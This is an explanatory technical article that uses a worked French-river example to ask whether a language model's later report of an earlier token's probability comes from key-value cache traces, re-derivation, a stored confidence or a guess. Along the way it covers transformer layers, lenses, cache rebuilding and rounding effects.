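# Whether a language model recomputes or remembers its earlier next-token probabilities

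## How a token is chosen, and what a later report about it could rest on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but the German word "Energieinhalt" takes three (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Together, these probabilities are the next-token distribution. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. Repeating this step produces a whole reply.

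In standard generation, the software discards the distribution after each draw and passes on only the token, as Zhuang, Liu and colleagues describe in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025). (Their own method feeds back a blend of the two, which raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across four models and four benchmarks.) The conversation therefore doesn't include the probabilities. If a user later asks how likely a word was when the model wrote it, the model will usually answer anyway, and its answer could rest on traces of the earlier computation, on a fresh calculation from the same text, or on very little.

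### From text to probabilities

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer assigns a vector, a long list of numbers, to each token position in the text and passes it up through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. In the lower layers, the vector mostly represents the token at that position. According to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, it usually represents the next token near the top of the stack.

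Most of the computation in a layer handles each position separately, but attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. To update a position, attention compares its query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Roughly, a position's key determines which later positions use information from it, and its value is the information they get. Attention in these models never uses later positions, so nothing computed at a position depends on the tokens that follow.

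Keys and values at earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, so the software can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) divides generation into two phases. In the first, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. In the second, it writes its reply token by token and adds new entries as it goes. The cache can become very big. By the paper's figures, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. The cache does not contain the finished probabilities, though it may contain some of the work that led to them. The cache and the tokens themselves are all that a later position has from the earlier computation.

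After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 1.70 higher than another's is about 5.5 times as probable, because *e* to the power 1.70 is about 5.5.

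Before the softmax, the software may divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values shift probability towards the leading tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even.

### A river with a one-in-ten chance

Suppose a user asks a model to name a French river and, for simplicity, that each river's name is a single token. The model computes the distribution below, and the draw produces "Rhône". The two right-hand columns use each token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

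| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loire | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Seine | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Rhône | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.15 |

The surprisal of "Rhône" is therefore 2.30 nats. A certain token would have a surprisal of 0. "Surprisal" is a purely mathematical term here, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns against thinking that a "surprised" model is surprised in the human sense.

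The last column adds up to about 1.07 nats, which is the entropy of the distribution. Entropy is the average surprisal, and it measures how spread out the probabilities are. Counting "everything else" as a single option makes this value a little too low. If fifty tokens shared that last 0.05 equally, the entropy would be 1.27. Both values are unusually high for a chat model. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text.

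The user now asks how likely "Rhône" was. The answer is 0.10 if the software used a temperature of 1 and left no tokens out of the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of drawing "Rhône" falls to about 0.025. Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. With that share at 0.8, Loire and Seine fill the group, and "Rhône" could not have been drawn. These settings act on the network's output after its last layer, so they affect the network only through the tokens chosen. From here on, "the distribution" means the one the model computed before any such adjustment.

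### Four possible sources of the answer

The predicting position is the one just before "Rhône", where the network computed the next-token distribution. The report position comes later, where the model outputs the probability it reports.

The model may have kept something from the first of these. As the network computed the distribution, its layers also produced keys and values at the predicting position, and these may encode that Loire was the most likely candidate and Rhône a distant third. Such information is called a **retained trace**. To use it, the report position has to draw on the predicting position's cache entries, either directly or through positions in between. Those entries are not enough on their own, because the network computed them before the draw and they cannot identify the token that was drawn. A later step has to match that token with the information about the candidates,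 which could happen as early as the position of "Rhône" itself.

The model could also report on its earlier prediction without using any such trace. The request for a French river is still in the conversation and the weights have not changed, so the model could work out again how it would answer. This is **re-derivation**. The model has to use the text before "Rhône" and disregard everything from that word onward, including the user's sudden interest in it. It still uses the cache, since that is how a later position gets information about any earlier text, but it retrieves the content of the request rather than a retained trace of the earlier prediction's outcome.

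The model might also report a different quantity from the one the user asked about. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model computes its confidence in an answer only when asked, or forms a judgement while answering and stores it for later use. The experiments favoured the second account. The report position would have to read this **stored evaluation** from the cache just after the answer, and the evaluation would concern the quality of the answer. In the river example, a sound evaluation would be close to certainty because the Rhône is a French river, but the probability of the word was 0.10. A model that replies "very likely" could therefore be accurately reporting its confidence in the answer instead of the word's probability. The user's question allows this reading, because "how likely" can also mean "how likely to be correct".

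The last candidate is a **guess** from general knowledge about text. The Loire is the longest river in France and the Seine runs through Paris, so people tend to name those first, and ten percent sounds about right for the Rhône. A guess requires the words of the conversation but no information about this model's prediction. It may not even involve this much reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models may make up claims about their mental states without any internal examination. There is no sharp line between a guess and a poor re-derivation, but re-derivation runs the model's own predictive machinery on this particular context, while a guess relies on facts that would serve equally well for any other model.

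A model could use more than one of these. For instance, its report could start from a rough guess that a weak trace then shifts.

### Why a correct answer does not identify its source

Suppose the model answers "about ten percent". That answer could come from a retained trace or from re-derivation, since the same weights applied to the same text give the same distribution. It could also come from the guess about famous rivers. The stored evaluation looks like an unlikely source here, but it wouldn't for a question with a single obvious answer, where the model's token probability and its confidence in being right would both be high.

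A model could guess many of its earlier probabilities accurately, even when asked about thousands of tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats on chat replies, and at that entropy the leading token has a probability of at least 0.98. A model that always answered "almost certain" would therefore be nearly right for about half of its tokens, without consulting anything. Less crude guesses would be more accurate, since some words are predictable in almost any text.

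Researchers have already had this argument about temperature. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, described a model that correctly inferred its own temperature from a sentence it had written, and counted this as a minimal case of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that such reports followed the style of the sentence: models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. Song and colleagues compare the case to a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever. The report is true and was caused by the fever, but anyone else in the room could have made it by reading the same thermometer.

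Under a stricter proposed test, a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Philosophers call this kind of advantage privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the same idea to separate reports that depend on internal states from inferences based on public evidence. In the river example, the model would have to report the probability more reliably than an outsider who estimates it from the conversation. A retained trace could pass this test, but a guess would fail. Re-derivation is harder to classify because an outsider without the weights cannot do it, but one who has them can get exactly 0.10 by running the text through the model, which takes the computation of that run.

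Looking inside the network may not settle the question either, because information can be present and easy to extract without affecting what the model reports. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences inside a partly trained model. A simple classifier located the disturbed sentence from the model's activations 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers stayed at chance.

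The source of a report matters because people mostly ask for one when they cannot check it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that most deployed models do not give users access to token probabilities, which is why users ask for confidence in words. Each source has a different weakness. If engineers had altered the model's activations during the original answer, a retained trace could reflect the change, whereas re-derivation would give the probability based on the text alone. Someone who took a stored evaluation of 95 percent as the chance of getting "Rhône" again would be badly misled, since nine out of ten repeats of the question would produce another river or something else. A guess is least reliable when the model's predictions are unusual, and those are the predictions an auditor looking for odd behaviour would ask about.

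## What later positions can read from the earlier prediction

After the model samples a token, the keys and values from the position that predicted it stay in the cache, where later positions can attend to them. If the model picks "Rhône", only that word enters the text, but the cache may still hold traces of the other rivers. The objection that sampling erases these traces therefore applies only to the text. What the keys and values can contain depends on the layer they come from.

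### What the cache stores and what it leaves out

Let h(l, i) be the residual stream at position i after l layers, so that h(0, i) is the vector for the token itself before any layer has changed it. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out how each layer produces its keys and values. Slightly simplified, the equations are:

key(l, i) = A(l) · norm(h(l − 1, i))

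value(l, i) = B(l) · norm(h(l − 1, i))

A(l) and B(l) are weight matrices that stay fixed after training, and "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. Each layer applies attention first, then a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Attention uses only the keys and values of its own layer, so layer 2 at a later position cannot read what layer 5 stored at an earlier one.

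In a model with L layers, the distribution depends on the last vector alone:

p(i) = softmax(U · norm(h(L, i)))

The matrix U, called the unembedding, turns the vector into one logit per token.

The last layer computes its keys and values from its input, h(L − 1, i). No later layer computes keys and values from the last layer's output, h(L, i), so the cache has no entry for this vector, which determines the next-token distribution. The cache has no entries for the logits or probabilities either. The temperature, the top-p rule and the random draw are applied afterward, outside the network, so they have no entries of their own.

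Lack of space doesn't explain the omission. The table compares sizes for Llama-3.1-8B, assuming two bytes per number and using the model dimensions listed in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026).

| Item | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | one choice out of 128,256 | 17 bits, about 2 bytes |
| Next-token distribution | 128,256 probabilities | 257 kilobytes |
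| Final vector behind that distribution | 4,096 numbers | 8 kilobytes |
| Cache entry for one position, one layer | 2,048 numbers | 4 kilobytes |
| Cache entry for one position, all 32 layers | 65,536 numbers | 131 kilobytes |

The cache entry for a position is about sixty thousand times the size of the token. It is half the size of the full distribution, but the 4,096 numbers of the final vector are enough to produce all 128,256 probabilities, and a record of the three most likely rivers with rough probabilities would need much less space. However, each layer's keys and values together have half as many numbers as the vector they come from, so they can't preserve everything in it.

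### How depth limits what a report can use

Information that first appears at the predicting position after l layers can reach a later position in layer l + 1 at the earliest, so the later position has only the remaining layers in which to use it. Layers after l + 1 can still read it from the predicting position because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the residual stream persists unless another layer removes it.

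The next table illustrates this with a six-layer model that is predicting the next token at the position before "Rhône". "So far" means the value the network would give if it stopped at that layer. The surprisals are invented, except the last one, which comes from the river example.

| Layers completed | Surprisal of "Rhône" so far (nats) | Probability so far | First read by later positions in | What they have left after reading |
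|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.0001 | layer 1 | rest of layer 1 and five more layers |
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.0009 | layer 2 | rest of layer 2 and four more layers |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.0025 | layer 3 | rest of layer 3 and three more layers |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.011 | layer 4 | rest of layer 4 and two more layers |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.030 | layer 5 | rest of layer 5 and one more layer |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.067 | layer 6 | rest of layer 6 |
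| 6 | 2.3 | 0.100 | never | nothing |

If the report position reads from the predicting position in layer 6, the estimate there is about 7 percent, and only one feed-forward network remains to combine it with the user's question and produce the start of an answer. Reading in layer 5 leaves one more layer for this work, but the estimate there is 3 percent. The read also depends on the report position's query. In layer 5, that query is computed from the output of the position's first four layers, which must already have encoded that the question is about the probability of "Rhône" and which position to read from.

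Passing the information through a position in between takes another layer. The position of "Rhône" could read the candidates in layer 5 and record that its own token was the third choice, and the report position could read that record in layer 6. This works only with candidates that were present after four layers. Later positions can read anything the predicting position adds in layer 5 only in layer 6, the last layer, so the report position would have to read it directly.

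A later position could estimate the earlier probability somewhat better than the table suggests. If the last two layers usually raise the probability of a token like "Rhône" by a similar factor, training could build that correction into the weights, and the model would report about 10 percent after reading 3 percent. The model would be extrapolating from an unfinished prediction, so its estimate would be wrong when the last layers did something unusual.

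The finished prediction can reach the lower layers only through the token the software draws from it. That token enters at the bottom of the next position and passes through every layer, so a model can get around the depth limit by writing information down. If it writes "the Loire was more likely" straight after naming the Rhône, its late layers may have shaped those words by reading the cache, and every layer can use the words from then on. But the comparison is then visible in the text, and it contains only as much detail as the model wrote down.

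Large models have more layers in which a later position can use an earlier prediction. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so if a prediction were nearly complete after 100, a later position would still have 25 full layers and part of another to process what it read. How much the depth limit matters in practice therefore depends on how late predictions form.

### How much of the prediction exists before the last layer

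The simplest tool for finding out is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the network's final step to an earlier layer, as if no layers remained:

logit lens(l, i) = softmax(U · norm(h(l, i)))

The result is a provisional distribution for every layer. The lens can miss a candidate that a layer represents in a form U doesn't decode. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, the lens's average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a 160-million-parameter model differed from a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family by 0.0068 bits.

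Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

tuned lens(l, i) = softmax(U · norm(T(l) · h(l, i) + b(l)))

The researchers train the matrix T(l) and the vector b(l) to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final distribution, and leave the model unchanged. With this correction, the provisional distributions approach the final one fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Neither lens shows how the model uses the information. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite the logit lens's top token, and that information the model relies on may never rank near the top.

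Some of the prediction forms very early. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the eventual top token already ranked first rose from 20 to 35 percent. Many of these early matches may be easy ones. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top guesses in early layers are mostly very common tokens, and that later layers replace 60 to 80 percent of these common-token guesses. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the final ones.

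A model can have a list of candidate answers in its middle layers well before it selects one. When Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the models selected among them in the second half. To check this, they took the activations from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted them at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. After a transplant in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but after one in the later layers it tended to answer "positive" or "negative". In the river example, a later position might therefore be able to read from the middle layers that the Loire, Seine and Rhône were candidates, but not how probable each one was.

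The leading token often settles late in the layers. Hu ran six open models and recorded the layer from which the logit lens's top token stayed the same as the final one. In five of the six, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled with about three of the 24 layers to go. The logit lens itself may account for part of this lateness, since Lombardo and colleagues found that it detects almost nothing until roughly the last fifth of the layers.

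Reports about unlikely tokens face a further problem. In the two models where Hu examined the provisional distribution most closely, it became concentrated around the middle of the network, well before the top token was final. Hu combines this with an earlier finding that lower-ranked candidates settle after the top one. "Rhône" was a lower-ranked candidate in the river example, so a trace that reliably shows "Loire" ranked first could still be a poor guide to whether "Rhône" had a probability of 10 percent or 3.

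Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, measured something closer to what the user asks about: the surprisal, at every layer, of the word that actually comes next. They used ten models of the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and texts for which researchers had recorded human reading times. (People took slightly longer over words that the models resolved later, even when the final surprisal was the same.) Their summary measure, resolution depth, is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more:

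D = Σ v(l) · |s(l) − s(l − 1)| ÷ Σ |s(l) − s(l − 1)|

Here s(l) is the surprisal after l layers and v(l) = (l − ½) / L is the midpoint of layer l on a scale from 0 to 1. For the invented "Rhône" figures, the changes are 2.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 nats, and D is 0.39. The median in the ten models was between 0.38 and 0.50, so about half of the change typically happens in the lower half of the network.

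The rest takes much longer. For 60 to 89 percent of words, depending on the model, the change reached 90 percent only in the top fifth of the layers. Small changes in surprisal matter for a numerical report. In the "Rhône" example, 94 percent of the change is complete after five layers, but the probability is still 0.067 instead of 0.10. Better lenses might find the information in earlier layers, though. Riccio and Maturo used the published tuned lenses, which a later version of the tuned-lens paper describes as severely undertrained.

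The last few layers also seem to have a different function from the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a lens that estimates the average effect, across many texts, of a state at one layer on the model's current and later output. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts", which the model was not about to write. In the final few layers, it showed the predicted next token instead.

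Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, found a similar change in a small 12-layer transformer, using simple classifiers to recover the previous token from the current position's vector. The classifiers' error stayed low up to layer 10, at 2.16 nats, then jumped to 3.98 by layer 12, as the vector lost information about the context and came to encode a prediction instead. So later positions can make the least use of the layers that contain the most complete prediction. Adding layers may not help much, because in the models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the extra layers of larger models mostly lengthened the middle phase, where candidates compete, while the final phase took up a nearly constant number of layers.

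### Confidence that the last layer sets

In some models, the last layer contains parts that adjust confidence without changing the leading token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) described two kinds of neuron (single units in the layer's feed-forward network) in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They found one kind, entropy neurons, in several models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B.

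Entropy neurons write to directions of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, so their output barely changes any logit directly, but it does make the vector longer. The final normalisation then scales the whole vector back to standard size, which shrinks the part that determines the logits. All the logits move closer together and the distribution becomes flatter, much as it would at a higher temperature. To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activity of individual neurons in GPT-2 Small with its average value, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons they tested, but made little difference for randomly chosen neurons.

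Token frequency neurons, the other kind, raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is overall. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which models default to when they are very uncertain.

In the river example, flattening the distribution by shrinking every logit by a fifth would raise "Rhône" from 0.10 to about 0.13 without changing the order of the rivers. The last layer's feed-forward network makes this adjustment, so the result goes into h(L, i), which the cache never stores. At a later position, the model could recover all the candidates in the right order but still lack the adjustment. It could account for the adjustment only by estimating from the lower layers how strongly the feed-forward neurons that produce it would have acted.

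### What the architecture permits and what training rewards

Despite these limits, a language model can have access to its past internal states, contrary to a common claim. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argues this from how information flows through a transformer. A later position receives the results of earlier computation as well as the earlier words. These results reach it by an enormous number of routes, because information can move up through the layers and across to later positions in many different orders.

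At each layer of the six-layer model, information can stay where it is or jump to any later position. This gives 3,003 routes from the bottom of one position to the top of another ten tokens later. With 126 layers and a gap of 200 tokens, there are more than 10⁹⁰. The depth limit leaves fewer routes from higher layers. In the six-layer model, 66 remain from the state after three layers, 11 after four layers, and one after five. The routes from a given state don't necessarily carry different information, since they all start from the same vector.

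Experiments support the idea that a single stored state contains a usable prediction. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took one vector from the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B and inserted it into an unrelated prompt optimised to bring out the vector's contents. With vectors from the best layers, the model produced the original next token 97 percent of the time and the token after that 48 percent of the time. The later token was easiest to recover from the middle layers, after which the model still has plenty of computation left. The test was favourable, though. It used only places where the model had predicted the text correctly, moved the whole vector instead of just the keys and values, and recovered the most likely token without its probability.

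Janus's argument shows only that later positions can access the information. A model may have it in its cache and never learn to report it. Janus treats how models actually use these routes as a separate question, and one way to approach that question is to ask what training rewards.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, start from the fact that each vector in a transformer has two jobs. It helps predict the next token, and it supplies the keys and values for every later position. If loss(i) is the surprisal of the token that actually follows position i, the training signal for the computation at position i splits accordingly:

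signal(i) = effect on loss(i) + effect on loss(i + 1), loss(i + 2) and so on

The first term rewards a good prediction at the current position, and the others reward keys and values that make later tokens easier to predict. None of them directly rewards an accurate record of the distribution. Training would favor such a record only where it helped predict later text, for instance if knowing that a word was unexpected made the next one easier to guess. Answering questions about earlier token probabilities would rarely be such a case, because ordinary web pages contain few such questions.

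Monea and colleagues tested a modified transformer that processes each token in one step and predicts the next token in another. It keeps the keys and values from the processing step permanently, but later positions lose access to those from the prediction step after 64 tokens. At the largest size, 1.7 billion parameters, this model had an average surprisal of 2.390 nats on new text, compared with 2.458 for a standard transformer trained on the same tokens. Keeping old prediction states apparently did not help with predicting web text. A version that kept all of them in the cache had a higher surprisal than the one that discarded them, at 2.411 nats, and needed 75 percent more memory than the standard model.

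Kim went further and gave the two jobs separate weights. In these models, prediction steps cannot read from earlier prediction steps, and get information about the past only from the part that stores context. That part could still have learned to predict the next token itself, but it hardly did. When Kim tried to read the next token from its top layer, the average surprisal was 4.8 to 5.4 nats, compared with 5.24 for guessing from the current token alone and 3.5 to 3.7 for the top of the prediction part. The best design nevertheless predicted text better than standard transformers that used the same amount of compute at all four sizes tested, the largest with 327 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables.

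These models were small and were not trained to report their own probabilities. Such training might make traces of old predictions worth storing. But the results suggest that any prediction in an ordinary transformer's cache is there largely because the same vector has to both predict the next token and carry information to later positions. Kim's models, which separate these functions, would have almost no trace of the earlier prediction to use if a user asked how likely "Rhône" had been.

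## When rebuilding the stored state from the text gives the same result

Caches take up a lot of memory, so the software that runs a model may delete one when the user stops replying and rebuild it from the text when the conversation resumes. Suppose the model names the Rhône one evening and the user asks about its probability the next morning, after the cache has been deleted. The original entry from the position where the model predicted the name no longer exists. "Recompute" could then mean either rebuilding that entry from the text or deriving the probability again, so losing the original entry doesn't necessarily mean the model has to re-derive the probability.

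### What the software recomputes and what the model recomputes

The software rebuilds the cache by running the saved text through the same weights. It already has every token, so it can process all the positions at once. Attention never uses later positions, so the position before "Rhône" gets the same inputs as it did the evening before, and its layers produce the same keys and values. The network also recomputes the distribution over rivers at that position, but the software doesn't use it because the next token is already in the text.

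Re-derivation happens after any rebuilding of the cache, while the model processes the user's question and composes an answer. Either can happen without the other. If the old cache held a retained trace, the rebuilt one holds it too, and the model can read it at the report position. A model whose original cache is intact may still re-derive the probability without using the trace. Knowing whether the software kept or rebuilt the cache therefore doesn't reveal how the model arrived at its answer.

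### Deleting the cache

Qasim and colleagues tested whether models write the same text without a cache. They asked six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, to explain in simple terms why the sky is blue. Each model wrote 30 tokens with a normal cache. It then answered the same prompt with no cache, so the software reran the whole text through the network for every new token. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Qasim and colleagues concluded that the cache is "a speed optimisation and nothing more".

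Another comparison of the two approaches used 500 multiple-choice questions about how a text continues. Five models gave the same answers with both, but Gemma 3-4B's accuracy fell from 49.2 to 25.0 percent with the cache-free program, about the same as random guessing. Most of Gemma's layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the cache-free program did not apply this limit. Rebuilding the state from the text gives the same result only if the software follows the same rules as the original run.

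People often argue online about what this redundancy means. One side says the cache is only an optimisation, since the output is the same without it, and some on this side conclude that a model processing its own earlier reply has access only to the words. The other side says the keys and values are the model's internal state, because every new token depends on vectors the network computed at earlier positions.

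The first side is right that in ordinary generation the text and the weights determine the cache, so anyone who has both can regenerate it. But later positions still use the results of earlier computation, as the second side says, and rebuilding the cache makes the same results available again. A printed table of logarithms contains nothing that a reader couldn't calculate, but someone with ten seconds to answer will do much better with the table. Similarly, the report position has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute, so stored results can be useful there even if they could be recomputed from the text. The cache's redundancy therefore doesn't show that later positions make no use of it.

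### Rounding errors

An original cache and a rebuilt one would match in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so the order of operations matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. This example comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should produce the same text every time, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

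The main cause was the varying load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When the company switched to routines that use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for another program that runs language models, based on the same work.

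Rebuilding a cache also changes the order of additions, since the software processes many tokens at once instead of one at a time. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with and without a cache, for up to 128 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, the text differed in every case, even under greedy decoding, but no token changed with 32-bit numbers.

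This seems to contradict the perfect match Qasim and colleagues found. The length of their test probably explains part of the difference, since the Feynman experiment would also have shown perfect agreement if it had stopped after 30 tokens. The number format probably doesn't explain it, because Qasim and colleagues used bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits than the 16-bit format Chodavarapu and Xu used.

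Lorup (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, using a 14-billion-parameter model that writes three separate lines of reasoning and then merges them into an answer. On 200 difficult science questions, the model continued from the start of the merge twice, once with its original cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the same tokens. In bfloat16, the continuations differed on 166 of the 200. A follow-up on the same 200 texts compared caches built token by token with caches built all at once. The continuations again differed in bfloat16, but never with 32-bit numbers.

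Lorup then swapped whole caches between the two versions of the model and left the tokens unchanged. In all 67 cases where the continuations had differed, the new continuation followed the cache. The stored state can therefore change what a model writes next even when the preceding text is the same. But the differences came from small rounding errors that changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and their effects on the scores mostly cancelled out. The two versions' accuracy on the 200 questions differed by only one percentage point.

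Rounding matters even less for a report about a probability. In one training experiment, Thinking Machines Lab compared the probabilities computed by the software that trained a model with those computed by the software that generated its text. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, stayed around 0.001 nats, with occasional spikes. If the gap at the river position were that size, the second run would give "Rhône" a probability between about 0.09 and 0.11, so the model could say "about ten percent" from either cache.

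### When the text no longer determines the cache

Other differences between the text and the stored state can be much larger. To save memory, some systems evict cache entries, deleting those predicted to matter least. Qasim and colleagues tried five such methods on texts of 512 tokens. Even when the methods kept three quarters of the entries, only 6 to 28 percent of the next 50 tokens matched the output with a full cache. One early difference can change every token after it, so these figures may exaggerate the damage. If a system evicts the entry at the predicting position, the report position can no longer read the trace there, but rebuilding the cache from the full text would restore it.

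In other cases, rebuilding loses information. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software may drop the oldest text. Suppose it drops the request for a French river but keeps the answer. If it also keeps the cache entries for the remaining text, they still reflect the request, because the network computed them while the request was there. A cache rebuilt from the remaining text would not, and the entry before "Rhône" might contain no rivers.

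Some chat systems also remove the model's written reasoning from the conversation after each reply. Suppose the model gave "Rhône" a probability of 0.90 after reasoning that the user would prefer a river other than the Loire or the Seine, but would have given it 0.10 without that reasoning. The cache rebuilt from the shortened text would then contain a trace of the 0.10 prediction. The model would wrongly report 0.10 whether it read this trace perfectly or recomputed the probability from the shortened text.

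A company may also replace the model between two messages. The new model generally cannot use the old model's keys and values, so the software rebuilds the cache with the new weights. Any trace of next-token probabilities in the cache then reflects what the new model would have predicted, even though the old model wrote the reply.

Researchers sometimes create a mismatch between the cache and the text on purpose. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injects a known concept into the model's activations while the cache fills up, then stops injecting it before asking the model about it. The effects of the injection remain in the cache but don't appear in the text, so rebuilding the cache from the text would erase them.

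### Passing the distribution on with the token

Mixture of Inputs, the method that Zhuang and colleagues developed, creates a difference between text and state at every step. The user still sees only the sampled token. Ordinary software gives the next position the vector for that token, but Mixture of Inputs gives it a weighted average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary. The weight of token i is:

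w(i) = [H · p(i) + (β + 1 − H) · y(i)] ÷ (β + 1)

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, and y(i) is 1 if token i was sampled and 0 otherwise. H is the entropy of the distribution divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so H lies between 0 and 1. The user chooses β, and higher values give the sampled token more weight. Zhuang and colleagues derive the formula from Bayesian statistics by treating the distribution as a prior belief and the sampled token as evidence.

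The river distribution has an entropy of 1.07 nats. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is 11.76, so H is 0.091. The formula then gives these weights:

| Token | Probability | Weight if β = 1 | Weight if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhône (sampled) | 0.10 | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| Loire | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Seine | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The next position receives mostly "Rhône", plus a little "Loire" and "Seine" in the right proportion to each other. In most chat replies, the share of other tokens would be far smaller. At an entropy of 0.02 nats, for example, H is below 0.002.

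The blend could help with later reports because it carries information from the finished distribution into the bottom layer of the next position. The depth limit on ordinary traces therefore doesn't apply to it.

Zhuang and colleagues used models that had not been trained with blended inputs. Accuracy still rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and fell by 0.23 points in the other. Tuning may account for part of the average gain of 1.8 points. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers searched for each method's best settings, and Mixture of Inputs had six times as many combinations to try because of β. On the other two, they fixed the settings in advance, and the average gain was 1.3 points.

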